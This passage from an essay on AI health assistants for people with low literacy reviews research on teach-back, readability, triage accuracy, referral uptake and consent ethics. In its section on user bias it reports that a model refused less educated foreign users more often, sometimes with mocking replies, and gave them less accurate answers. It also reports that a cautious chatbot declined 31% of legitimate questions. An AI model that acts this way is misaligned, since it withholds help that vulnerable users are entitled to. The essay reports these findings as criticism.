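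These results are promising, but only the first is clearly based on what patients understood. A clinician's impression is a weaker measure, because a patient who seems calm and satisfied may still have misunderstood. All of these patients also had a medical team who could correct mistakes. The figures are averages, so one group of patients may have gained nothing.

Two experiments in *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, published in September 2026, tested comprehension. Adults recruited online had a median score of 4 after reading a letter that GPT-4 had written for easy reading, and 2 after reading a conventional one. The gap was smaller for medical and nursing students, who scored 4 with the GPT-4 letter and 3 with the conventional one. However, someone who reads little might not get through either letter.

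The closest recent test of checking understanding and explaining again is about privacy, not health. Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, had 293 parents review the privacy policy of a children's learning app and then take a six-question quiz. In three of the six versions, parents who got fewer than five answers right saw which ones they had missed, reviewed the material again and retook the quiz. Of these parents, 66.4% improved. Some would have improved anyway on a second try at the same questions, and no group retook the quiz without reviewing the material, so the benefit of the review is uncertain.

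In the other three versions, parents could consent whatever their score, and 97.3% of those who had scored too low still consented. If parents treat a chatbot's advice in the same way, an "OK, thanks" at the end of a call is almost no evidence of what they understood.

No one seems to have published a trial in which an AI assistant used teach-back with people who read little. Researchers have mostly used simulated patients. *DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on explaining hospital discharge plans to a language model playing patients who varied in personality, education and health literacy. The best model, GPT-5.5, gave almost no unsafe advice but covered only 70% of the checklist, partly because a question about procedures was badly worded. The simulated patients then answered questions about their own care and scored 0.72 out of 1 on average. Distrustful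 patients averaged 0.53 and neutral ones 0.80.

Real people may well do worse than simulated patients, as they did in Bean's experiment. The result for distrustful patients is still a useful warning, because people whom clinics have treated badly have good reason to be distrustful.

### Simplifying without losing the warning

Assistants still tend to write above the level that many people can comfortably read. In *DischargeBench*, GPT-5.5 wrote at a grade level of 8.5 and GPT-5.4-mini at 10.6, while the usual target for patients is grade 6 to 8. These figures come from the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which uses only the length of sentences and words:

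grade level = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

A developer who only tries to lower this number may remove warnings, because a warning usually makes a sentence longer. The following versions of the same advice show the problem.

| Wording | Grade level |
|---|---|
| "You can wait until morning, unless your child stops drinking or becomes hard to wake." | 6.0 |
| "You can wait until morning." | 2.9 |
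| "Go now if your child stops drinking or is hard to wake. If not, you can wait until morning." | 1.8 |

The second version is easier to read than the first, but it leaves out the warning, and that could kill a child. The third keeps the warning, puts it first, and gets the best score. A caveat seldom needs difficult language, but it needs its own sentence and should come before the reassurance, in case the person stops listening.

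Simplifying a medical report can introduce errors and leave out information. The ASCO Post's *AI Simplifies Patients' Comprehension of CT Reports* (2025) describes a trial with 200 cancer patients, half of whom got scan reports that a Llama model had simplified. Median reading time fell from seven minutes to two, and patients found the reports much easier to understand. But radiologists found factual errors in 6% of the simplified reports, omissions in 7% and inappropriate additions in 3%. The trial required a radiologist to review every simplified report, a safeguard that someone using a chatbot at home does not have.

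Newer models probably make fewer such errors, and simplifying an answer does not have to make it worse. Dababneh and colleagues describe one study in which GPT-4 lowered the reading level of its answers from twelfth grade to between seventh and eighth grade while keeping their quality high. In another, GPT-3.5's simplified text was easier to read but about 12% lower in quality. Adding information can also introduce errors. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* reports that GPT-4 made mistakes in summaries of consent forms when it went beyond the original text.

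One precaution is for the assistant to settle the medical content before simplifying the wording. It would list the points the answer must include, such as the danger signs, then write the answer in plain words and check it against the list. It can use the same list for teach-back.

### Whether some people get worse answers

An assistant could ask good questions, use short words and still give worse advice to people who write differently. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude Opus and a small Llama 3 model multiple-choice questions, each with a short description of the person asking. On a test of common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the person had little education or was not a native English speaker. The drop was largest when both were true.

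Claude Opus also refused to answer foreign users with little education almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when it was given no description of the user. The researchers judged 44% of its refusals to less educated users condescending or mocking. In one, it wrote the question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village."

People rarely start a conversation with a chatbot by giving their biography, so the experiment was somewhat artificial. It is less artificial now that assistants can remember what people told them in earlier conversations.

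Later studies changed the wording of the question instead. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, compared models with ten physicians on basic decisions, such as whether a patient could manage at home. GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. When the researchers rewrote the cases in more emotional or colloquial language, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 points. Some rewrites may have changed the medical facts, so the researchers separately analyzed the cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. In those cases, across changes of tone and gender, average accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o and 14.2 for a DeepSeek model, but did not fall for the physicians. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, also warn that models may misread clinical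 details when patients use everyday language.

Spelling mistakes may matter less, at least when the model has the right document. In *RESPECT*, Giorgi, Ryan and Kim (2026) tested GPT-4 on 36 questions about a consent form, then on reworded versions that included misspellings and slang. Its score for matching the correct answers fell only from 0.94 to 0.90. Their own, more cautious chatbot was better at declining questions it should not answer, but it also declined 31% of the legitimate ones, and someone who struggles to phrase a question may not try again.

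Results for newer models are more encouraging. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached the same conclusion when a question assumed that a treatment worked and when it assumed the opposite. The models contradicted themselves more often on these pairs than when they answered the same question twice, but plain language did not make this significantly worse than technical language did. But the researchers gave the models the relevant studies and used tidy, grammatical questions, so real messages could lead to more contradictions.

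*Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) reports no detectable overall difference between Persian and English scores for four leading models from 2025. But on up to a fifth of the questions, a model was right in one language and wrong in the other. Each model answered only once, so some of these reversals may be chance. The exams were in engineering, where much of the notation is the same in both languages, and models have far more Persian text to learn from than they have for many other languages.

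The average gap seems to have narrowed since 2024 but has not clearly closed. No one seems to have tested late-2026 models on health questions from people who write with many errors or use a language with little text online. Until someone does, a developer should test its own assistant by asking the same medical question in several ways and comparing the advice.

### Speech and translation

Speech removes the most obvious obstacle for someone who reads little, but a listener cannot look back at an earlier sentence. Spoken answers therefore need to be shorter than written ones, and the assistant should offer to repeat them.

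A trial in a Chinese hospital suggests that recorded speech can teach patients well. Sun, Xu and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Patient Health Education Using Voice Cloning and ChatGPT* (2026), randomly assigned 180 inpatients to ordinary teaching or to the same content in an AI-generated voice, cloned from either a physician or the patient. ChatGPT scored how well the teaching had worked, and experts checked the scores. The average was 73.2 with ordinary teaching, 86.7 with the physician's voice and 92.5 with the patient's own. The patients knew which kind of teaching they were getting, and the trial did not focus on people with low literacy.

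Copying a doctor's voice would be a bad idea for a public assistant, even if it teaches well, because it would encourage users to believe that a doctor is speaking. The opening explanation tries to correct that belief.

Advanced speech recognition systems get 10% to 15% of words wrong in structured clinical conversations, according to *AI-Augmented Teach-Back in Dentistry*, which describes this as accurate enough to follow what a patient means. In a 20-word answer, that is two or three wrong words, and a crying child in the background can cause more. Most errors will be harmless, but missing the "not" in "She's not drinking" would reverse the most important fact in the call. These errors are another reason for the assistant to repeat the facts back, and to treat a question about a danger sign as unanswered if the reply is unclear.

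The assistant should ask which language the person prefers and hold the whole conversation in it, including the teach-back. A literal translation of "fit" or "hard to wake" may sound odd or mean something milder, and hearing the person explain the advice in their own words is one of the few ways to find out. Developers should also have native speakers check the translated danger signs in advance, since these are too important to translate afresh on every call.

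### Questions and a teach-back turn for the mother

The mother in the invented case calls about her two-year-old's fever. The assistant asks one question at a time and waits for each answer.

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| "Can you wake your child up the way you usually can?" | A child who is hard to wake needs care at once. |
| "Has your child had a fit, with shaking or a stiff body?" | This can be a sign of serious illness. |
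| "What has your child had to drink since this morning?" | Small children dry out quickly. |
| "Look at your child's chest. Is the breathing faster than usual?" | The child may have a lung infection. |
| "What town or village are you near?" | There may be malaria in the area. |
| "What medicine has your child had since the fever started?" | Another dose could be too much. |

Suppose the answers are reassuring, there is no malaria nearby, and the advice is to watch the child at home tonight. The assistant has told her to leave for the clinic if the child won't drink, breathes fast or is hard to wake. It then checks:

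> I want to be sure I explained that well. Say your sister is looking after your child tonight. What would you tell her to go to the clinic for, even in the middle of the night?

The mother might mention drinking and breathing but forget the third sign. The assistant could reply:

> Yes, go if your child won't drink or is breathing fast. I should have made one more sign clearer. If your child is hard to wake up, go right away. How will you check that tonight?

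A good answer would be that she will wake the child before she goes to sleep, and perhaps once more in the night. If she says only that she'll keep an eye on things, the assistant can suggest waking the child and ask when she will do it. After two attempts it should stop asking, repeat the three signs slowly, and suggest that another adult in the house listen too.

No one has tested this wording with parents, and the question about the sister could confuse someone who has no sister or nobody to help her. A developer should test the wording with people who read little before using it, and have a clinician check that the danger signs suit the places where people will use the assistant.

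## Deciding when and how to refer someone to care

After asking its questions, an assistant has to recommend a level of care, such as staying at home, seeing a doctor this week or going to the hospital now. Clinicians call this judgment *triage*. *Under-triage* means recommending less urgent care than the case needs, and *over-triage* means recommending more urgent care than it needs.

### When a trip is worth making

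An assistant should refer someone when the expected benefit of going is greater than the cost:

chance of serious illness × harm avoided by going > cost of going

Dividing both sides by the harm avoided gives the lowest chance of serious illness at which a referral is worthwhile:

referral threshold = cost of going ÷ harm avoided by going

Going to a doctor now can mean paying a fare, losing wages and spending hours in a waiting room full of sick people. It prevents only the harm that waiting would add, which can be much smaller than the harm the illness does. A broken toe hurts, but if a doctor can do no more for it tonight than tomorrow, going tonight prevents very little harm.

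Suppose the harm avoided in a serious case is 200 times the burden of a trip. The threshold for referral is then a 1 in 200 chance of serious illness, or 0.5%. If everyone who went had exactly that chance, 199 out of 200 would find they hadn't needed to go, and the advice would still have been reasonable. The 200 is only an illustration, and the burden is greater for people who live far from care or can't easily pay for it.

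We can use the same numbers to compare whole policies. Imagine that 1,000 people ask about their symptoms and 10 have an emergency. If an assistant catches 90% of the emergencies and sends 30% of the other people to care, it catches 9 emergencies, misses 1 and sends 297 people needlessly. The table compares this policy with three others, counting 1 for each trip and 200 for each missed emergency.

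| Policy | Trips | Emergencies missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send nobody | 0 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Send everybody | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Catch 90%, send 30% of the rest | 306 | 1 | 506 |
| Catch all 10, send 60% of the rest | 604 | 0 | 604 |

Sending everybody is better than sending nobody, because the average user's 1% chance of an emergency is already above the threshold. The assistant improves on that by picking out people who can safely stay at home. Of the 694 people it keeps at home, one has an emergency, or about 0.14%.

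The policy in the last row misses no emergencies but is worse overall, because catching one more emergency takes 297 more needless trips. It would be the best policy if missing an emergency were 400 times as bad as a needless trip. A developer therefore has to decide how many needless trips are as bad as one missed emergency, and should publish that number.

Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, modeled a similar trade-off for hospital emergency departments. They projected that AI would lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits. Even the least favorable combination, 10 more false alarms for each additional illness caught, would be well worth it if missing one illness is as bad as 200 false alarms. But these projections depend on the model's assumptions. A false alarm is also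 less of a burden in a hospital, where the patient has already made the trip.

To apply a threshold, an assistant needs a probability it can rely on. Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested 16 models that give a probability for each level of urgency instead of a written answer. The best ones triaged 72.1% of 233 synthetic cases correctly, but they agreed with an existing triage algorithm on only 56.1% of 10,000 real cases.

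The models were more useful for spotting emergencies early, from a few facts about the person and answers about warning signs. The best had an AUC of 0.87 and, with a 5% margin of error, could classify about half of users as having an emergency or not. The other half would need more questions. If a 5% margin means that one in 20 people kept at home could have an emergency, that is ten times the risk the threshold above allows.

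### ChatGPT Health and the 52% figure

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues gave it 60 written patient cases (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). The cases covered 30 situations, each written twice, once with test results and vital signs and once with only symptoms and history. Three physicians used medical guidelines to decide how urgent each case was.

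The researchers tested 16 variants of each vignette and collected 960 answers. The variants differed in the patient's race and gender, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care. The barriers included a lack of insurance or transportation, according to *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), an announcement from Mount Sinai, the lead researchers' institution. Half of the vignettes had a single correct level of urgency, and ChatGPT Health did worst on the most and least urgent of these.

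| Correct advice | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

The 65% over-triage rate is less serious than it sounds because ChatGPT Health did not send any of the over-triaged patients to the emergency room (Healthcare Brew, 2026). It told them to do things like make a doctor's appointment, which wastes less than a night in the emergency room would. However, it over-triaged 95% of the mild cases that came without measurements, compared with 34% of those that had them. People at home seldom have lab results, so the rate in everyday use may be closer to 95%.

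The emergencies were asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood of people with diabetes. In the asthma case, a 36-year-old had been wheezing for 12 hours and used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. ChatGPT Health often noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In an additional test with stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, it chose the emergency department all 128 times. It seems to have handled textbook emergencies better than dangers that build up over hours.

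Relatives who played down the symptoms affected the recommendation only in borderline cases, where the physicians accepted either of two levels of urgency. In those cases, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of answers when a relative had played down the symptoms and in 3.3% when no one had, mostly toward less urgent care. Few of these shifts can have been dangerous, since only 3 of the 480 answers to borderline cases were less urgent than the physicians would accept. Still, if a mother says that her sister thinks the fever is nothing, the assistant should ask what the sister has seen rather than simply treat her opinion as evidence.

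Barriers to care had no significant effect on the recommendations, although the test was too small to rule out a meaningful one.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also checked whether a banner with a crisis line appeared when patients had suicidal thoughts. It appeared in 41 of 224 answers, with no sensible pattern. For one patient who had a specific method in mind, it appeared all 16 times when the message contained only symptoms and never when it also contained lab results. Overall, the banner appeared in 17% of answers when the patient had identified a method and 20% when the patient had not, so the totals only weakly support the description of the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk" by a senior researcher quoted by Mount Sinai. Still, the banner is worryingly unreliable if adding lab results can make it disappear.

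### The same emergencies in other formats

The 52% figure comes from only four vignettes, with 16 answers to each.

| Emergency vignette | Under-triaged by ChatGPT Health |
|---|---|
| Asthma, with measurements | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with measurements | 5 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |

In the peer review file for Ramaswamy and colleagues, a reviewer points out that the system looks better if textbook emergencies are also counted, since it then missed 33 of 192. Of those 33 errors, 28 concerned a single asthma patient.

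Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, raised a different objection, that people do not talk to a chatbot the way the original test did. Each message in that test told ChatGPT Health to use only the information given and to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first. The researchers therefore gave the 60 vignettes to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in four formats, leaving out the variants with relatives and barriers.

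| Format | Under-triaged, four emergency vignettes | Correct, all 60 vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original message, answer with a letter | 17% | 82% |
| Original wording, answer in free text | 35% | 81% |
| Patient's wording, answer in free text | 50% | 79% |
| Patient's wording, answer with a letter | 21% | 84% |

The format hardly changed overall accuracy, but it tripled the apparent rate of missed emergencies. Two language models scored the free-text answers and counted only the main recommendation. All the answers they scored as under-triage fell into the category "within 24 to 48 hours," although many recommended same-day care. For the ketoacidosis case without measurements, the typical reply was to check blood sugar and ketones (the acids that build up in this condition) now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them.

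Of the 720 free-text answers, 60% made more urgent care depend on something the user had to check or report. For the emergency vignettes, 34 of 48 did. Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that this is how chatbots work, because the user's next message would settle the question, but a single-message test scores the answer without that message.

This is a good criticism of the 52% figure, but it doesn't show that the advice is safe. Conditional advice protects people only if they can make the check, do make it, and act on the result. The ketoacidosis reply told patients who could not check to go anyway, and every conditional referral should include a default like that. It is unknown whether people who can check will do so and act on the result, since no one in this test sent a second message.

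OpenAI's response was similar. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold." According to Medical Economics, the company added that it had built ChatGPT Health for conversations with follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people could use it so far. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue in the peer review file that real users give less complete information than a vignette does, so the real error rate is probably higher. A conversation can fill in the missing details, as OpenAI says, but participants in Bean's experiment also had conversations and still chose the right level of care less than half the time.

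Some of the original findings still hold despite the criticism. The six other models chose the emergency department 12 times out of 12 when given the asthma case with measurements in the original format. ChatGPT Health chose it 3 times out of 16, so the format alone can't explain its failure. According to the study's log, ChatGPT Health was running on GPT-5-mini, a small model, which may be part of the reason. Both research teams also found that triage was less accurate overall when a case contained only symptoms, and symptoms are usually all that people at home can provide.

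The asthma case without measurements is harder to interpret. In every format, the six models mostly recommended something less than immediate emergency care. Either the models are making the same mistake or the "correct" answer is too strict. The clinician who checked a sample of answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues thought it was too strict, and rated 20 of the 23 as safe. With one clinician on one side and three on the other, the question remains open.

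Fraile Navarro's team also told the models to reason like a frontline clinician and to consider separately how serious a condition might be and how soon the patient needs care. With this instruction, GPT-5.3 Instant got 90% of the vignettes right, the best result in the study. That result comes from a single run, but a developer could easily try the same instruction.

In Riddle (2026), *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, the Harvard researcher Adam Rodman discourages people from using AI to triage emergencies. That is good advice for people who already know they are facing an emergency, but many people ask AI because they don't know whether they are.

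### Psychiatric emergencies

A larger test in March and April 2026 found fewer missed emergencies and a great deal of over-triage. Weilnhammer and colleagues gave 15 chatbots 112 psychiatric vignettes, divided equally among four levels of urgency. Another language model had rewritten each vignette as a long message from the patient or someone close to them that included all the relevant facts.

The chatbots underestimated the urgency of 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time recommending care within 24 to 48 hours. They often identified that the person was deteriorating badly, but gave too much weight to the absence of a familiar warning sign such as suicidal intent or violence. They gave all 23 wrong answers the same high confidence rating they gave nearly every answer.

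In 763 of their 786 errors, the chatbots recommended more urgent care than the person needed. They did worst with people who needed an assessment within a week, over-triaging 80% of those cases. The chatbots that missed the fewest emergencies also tended to over-triage the most, as expected from the table of policies.

The chatbots ranked the cases in a similar order of urgency and differed mainly in where they set the thresholds between levels. Weilnhammer and colleagues worked out a correction for each chatbot and applied it to new messages about the same cases. Accuracy improved, and the chatbots missed no more emergencies than before. A developer may therefore be able to reduce over-triage by adjusting the thresholds, without a better model, although the correction has not yet been tried on new cases.

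The chatbots did not miss more emergencies when they answered in a sentence instead of choosing a level, unlike in the test by Fraile Navarro and colleagues. Perhaps one sentence leaves less room for conditions. Any two of the clinicians who rated the vignettes chose the same level only 63% of the time. Some of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes its own health assistant. The messages were also far more complete than those a person in crisis is likely to write.

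### Whether people act on a referral

A correct referral doesn't help if the person stays at home, and people seem more willing to follow advice to stay home than advice to seek care. In *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026) analyzed 116,890 sessions on Symptomate, a free symptom-checking website. Users could choose between a questionnaire and a chat with a language model, and the same medical software made the triage decision in both. Afterwards, some users said what they planned to do.

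| Advice | Chat users who planned to follow it | Questionnaire users who planned to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Care for yourself at home | 85% | 62% |
| See a doctor | 28% | 32% |
| See a doctor within 24 hours | 31% | 33% |
| Go to the emergency room | 24% | 11% |
| Call an ambulance | 12% | 5% |

In the example of 1,000 users, the assistant identified 9 of the 10 emergencies. If only 24% of those nine people went to the emergency room, that would be about two people. Detecting the tenth emergency would then matter much less than persuading people to go.

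The real situation is probably not that bad. People who are really ill may be more willing to seek care, and some of those told to call an ambulance may have planned to drive to the hospital. Some may also have been right to ignore the advice. The chat users seem more likely to follow the advice than the questionnaire users, but the two groups are hard to compare because 31% of chat users answered the survey and only 6% of questionnaire users did. The researchers work for Infermedica, the company behind the website.

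Earlier research found the same reluctance to seek emergency care. *A scoping review on the use and usefulness of online symptom checkers* reports that 57% to 67.5% of people followed the advice of digital triage tools. The lower figure seems to come from a Dutch study, described in *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*, in which 20 of 35 people followed the advice. Both reviews note that people told to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department often preferred a family doctor or another less urgent option. Many thought the tools were too cautious. If they were right, over-triage wastes trips and may also teach people to ignore a referral they need.

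People's plans are also a poor guide to what they do. A September 2026 review, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, found that the evidence on whether people follow chatbots' advice is largely about what they intend to do. The best evidence on actual behavior comes from a symptom checker made by Ada Health, which asks structured questions. *From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) followed patients who used it in the app of CUF, a private healthcare network in Portugal, and drew on medical records and a survey to find out what 721 of them did next.

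Only 45% of the patients did what they had said they would do after reading the report, but what they did was appropriate more often than what they had planned. Among patients who did not go to an emergency department, a panel of doctors judged 30% of the original plans appropriate. Among those with a recorded plan both before and after the report, the share of appropriate plans rose only from 30% to 35%. By comparison, 64% of what patients did was appropriate.

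The app may have changed what people did by letting them book the care it recommended. It showed them suitable options, such as a video consultation or a same-day appointment, only after they had stated their plans. That sequence is consistent with this explanation, but the study had no control group and did not record which options each person clicked. Some patients may have departed from their plans because their symptoms changed. The patients also had money and quick access to doctors, and the app told them not to use it in emergencies, so the result is weak evidence about how a frightened parent far from a hospital would act.

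Even with these advantages, some people did not follow urgent advice. The checker recommended emergency care for two patients, one with pneumonia and one with a suspected broken wrist. Both had planned to go to the emergency department, but one saw a family doctor instead and the other saw a specialist.

Cotte and colleagues also cite a randomized trial in which 27% of people changed their minds about how urgent a case was after using a symptom checker, compared with 17% after using a general-purpose language model. People evidently follow everyday health suggestions, as most did in the UK trial by Luettgau and colleagues, more readily than advice to go to the hospital.

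### What a usable referral contains

Telling someone "Please seek medical attention" leaves them to work out where to go, how soon, and what to say on arrival. If a man has a swollen calf after a long flight, an assistant could tell him each of these things.

| Part of the referral | What the assistant could say |
|---|---|
| Reason | "One swollen calf after a long flight can mean a blood clot." |
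| Where | "Go to a hospital that can scan your leg. A pharmacy can't check for this." |
| How soon | "Go today, even if it starts to feel better." |
| What to say on arrival | "Tell them, 'My calf swelled up after a flight, and I'm worried about a clot.'" |
| What would change the plan | "If you get chest pain or trouble breathing, call an ambulance." |

Giving the reason for the referral may reduce people's suspicion that the tool is too cautious. The sentence for the front desk lets the man tell staff the most important fact from a conversation they have not seen. Without it, he might say only that his leg hurts, and wait for hours. An assistant can write a longer summary for people who are comfortable with text, but someone who reads little needs a sentence short enough to remember.

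The assistant must also know which country the person is in before it gives an emergency number.

When an assistant advises someone to wait, it should also give *safety-net advice*, explaining which changes should make them seek care, where to go and how soon. "See a doctor if it gets worse" is too vague, because a parent may not know what "worse" looks like in a small child. Good safety-net advice names signs the parent can see or hear. It also sets a deadline for seeking care even if nothing has changed, because an illness may fail to improve without ever producing those signs.

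Safety-net advice can also make it reasonable to send fewer people to care immediately. In the earlier example, going at once avoided a harm of 200. If safety-net advice gets half of the people with an overlooked emergency to care in time, going at once avoids a harm of only 100 on average, and the threshold rises from 0.5% to 1%. If people forget the advice or don't act on it, the threshold stays at 0.5%. A developer who relies on safety-net advice to justify keeping people at home therefore needs to know how many of them follow it.

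### A referral for the mother

The World Health Organization's guidelines for treating sick children list general danger signs for those between two months and five years old. A child needs urgent care if he or she cannot drink or breastfeed, vomits everything, has had or is having convulsions during the illness, or is lethargic or unconscious. The guidelines are for health workers who can see the child, so an assistant on the phone has to turn the signs into questions a parent can answer.

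The assistant's questions about the two-year-old already cover drinking, fits and waking. The assistant should also ask about vomiting: "Does everything your child swallows come back up?"

Suppose the mother says that her child has drunk nothing since morning and is hard to wake. The assistant should stop asking questions and tell her to go:

> Your child needs to see a nurse or doctor at the clinic now. Don't wait for morning. A child who won't drink and is hard to wake may be very sick, and I can't find out why over the phone. When you get there, don't wait in line. Tell the first nurse you see, "My child won't drink and is hard to wake." Who can take you there now?

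The closing question gets her to start planning the trip, much as the Portuguese app let people book an appointment. Once she has found a ride, the assistant can tell her to bring any medicine the child has had, and to offer small sips on the way only if the child is awake enough to swallow. It should also check that the clinic is open, or have someone call ahead while she gets ready, because the child could die if they travel three hours and find it closed.

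If the child has no danger signs, is breathing normally and does not live in an area with malaria, the assistant could give this safety-net advice instead:

> Your child can stay home tonight. Watch how your child is drinking, breathing and waking. Go to the clinic right away, even at night, if your child won't drink, throws up everything, is breathing fast, has a fit or is hard to wake. If the fever is still there in two days, go then, even if nothing else has changed.

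Grouping the signs under drinking, breathing and waking should make them easier to remember after hearing them once. The advice should also include fast breathing, although it is not one of the general danger signs. A clinician should check the two-day limit against local guidelines, because the child has already had a fever for two days. The clinic is also three hours away, so the child will go without care for at least that long even if the mother leaves at the first danger sign.

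## Advising people who have few alternatives

Advice to go to a clinic can be correct but useless to a mother who lives three hours from one. Many people ask an assistant because they can't reach or afford a doctor. Relying on it heavily isn't obviously a mistake for them, because their only other option may be to do nothing.

Research ethicists have had the same argument about people who join clinical trials because they have no better way to get care.

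### Therapeutic expectation

In *Why do individuals agree to enrol in clinical trials?*, Mfutso-Bengo, Ndebele and colleagues (2008) studied Malawian adults who had taken part in various research projects. Most had joined for the ancillary care, the treatment a trial provides alongside whatever it is testing. Government hospitals were crowded and often had no drugs. The participants did not think the research procedures themselves would make them healthier, so Mfutso-Bengo and colleagues call their decisions rational and doubt that "therapeutic misconception" describes them.

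They seem to be right about these participants, since a person can know that a study exists to produce knowledge and still join for the clinic that comes with it. But *Perceptions of Research Bronchoscopy in Malawian Adults with Pulmonary Tuberculosis* reports that other Malawians, in group discussions, had trouble telling research procedures from ordinary care, and that some expected individual feedback on how their treatment was going.

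*Decision making in a clinical trial for a life-threatening illness* (Lawrence, Ssali and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed study of such a decision. The trial compared two treatments for cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection of the brain that mostly affects people with HIV. The researchers interviewed 38 trial participants in Botswana and Uganda, along with 20 people who had consented on a patient's behalf and 31 members of the research teams.

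Joining the trial was probably a very good decision. Within ten weeks, 24.8% of patients on the new treatment and 28.7% of those on the standard one had died. Earlier studies had found death rates of 40% to 70% with the drugs the hospitals normally had. The comparison with those studies is not randomized, but the gap is large and favors both arms of the trial.

Yet the participants understood little of what they had joined. Few grasped randomization, and none knew that the trial's drugs were better than the hospital's. One still did not realize after the trial ended that it had been research. But they had noticed that the research team gave its patients more time and attention, and some changed their minds about joining after watching how other patients on the ward were treated. Many were afraid of the repeated lumbar punctures, in which a doctor drains fluid through a needle in the back,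 because they knew someone who had died after one. When a Ugandan woman's family warned that the doctors would experiment on her, she answered that "if I become a laboratory mouse and come out alive I would have won."

Lawrence and colleagues call this *therapeutic expectation*, a realistic belief that joining a trial will bring better care than is otherwise available, and they argue that the choice was informed and voluntary. "Informed" overstates it, because the participants knew little beyond the fact that mattered most to their decision. The researchers also interviewed nobody who had refused to join. They interviewed only people whose patients were still alive six weeks into the trial, and those people were likely to think they had chosen well.

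### Structural coercion

*Expanding the frame of voluntariness in informed consent* (Fisher, 2013) introduced the term *structural coercion* for the way social, economic and political conditions push people into research. They join because they have no other way to get treatment or an income, even though nobody threatens them. In *The 'empty choice'*, Kingori (2015) explains that people in this position may understand the study perfectly well and still have no other option. Kingori spent years with frontline research staff in East and West Africa, who felt they were offering people a choice in name only. A researcher in the meningitis trial said much the same about the usual promise that refusing to join won't affect a patient's care: "No, here it does, structurally it does."

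Lawrence and colleagues reply that this view underrates the participants by treating joining as something that happened to them, when many had argued with relatives, hidden their decision from them or held out until they had seen the results on the ward. This is a fair point about how people decide, but it does not answer the complaint about the options they had.

*Could the Decision of Trial Participation Precede the Informed Consent Process?* (Paré Toe, Ravinetto et al., 2013) gives some support to both sides. The researchers surveyed parents and guardians at a health center in Burkina Faso where two malaria treatments were being compared in children. Almost half of the local population lived on less than a dollar a day, and families had to pay for malaria care. Of the 162 parents and guardians whose children joined the trial, 70.4% had already decided to take part when they came looking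 for the research team. Right after the consent process, 8 of them knew the purpose of the study and 4 could say that it carried any risk. In a later survey, 2 of 70 knew that they could leave the trial.

These parents had reason to act as they did. Both drugs were already recommended treatments, the care was free, and the team tested a child's blood before treating malaria. Paré Toe and colleagues suggest that some parents had no interest in the details. But some also hid symptoms, or medicine they had already given, because the truth might have kept their child out of the trial. Hiding this information could have put the child at risk.

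The same thing happens in rich countries. WHYY's *Seeking free medical care* quotes an American psychiatrist who runs drug company trials and says about half of his patients join because they have no insurance or too little. They get free visits every two weeks for six to nine months, until the trial ends. Poverty only partly explains this. *Patients’ motivations for participating in cardiovascular clinical trials*, a South African study, notes that British diabetes patients also gave access to care and regular follow-up as reasons for joining a trial.

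Ethicists disagree about whether anyone should interfere when people join trials to get health care. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that it is wrong to block a deal that both sides agree to and benefit from, and unfair to exclude people from a trial because they are already badly off. Camporesi and Mameli (2016), in *Trading participation for access to health-care*, answer that a few months of care may not make up for risks that appear later. They add that sponsors who profit from unjust conditions help keep those conditions in place, and that stopping a trial is sometimes justified.

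Wertheimer's argument seems stronger on the narrow question of whether to let people use AI assistants, because taking an assistant away from someone who has no doctor would not get her one. The worry about keeping bad conditions in place still applies to governments and insurers, which could treat a cheap chatbot as a reason not to open a clinic.

### Being right to use an assistant and wrong about what it can do

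A person can be right to use an assistant and still have false beliefs about it, in which case the assistant should correct those beliefs without discouraging the person from using it.

| What the mother thinks | Is she right? | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
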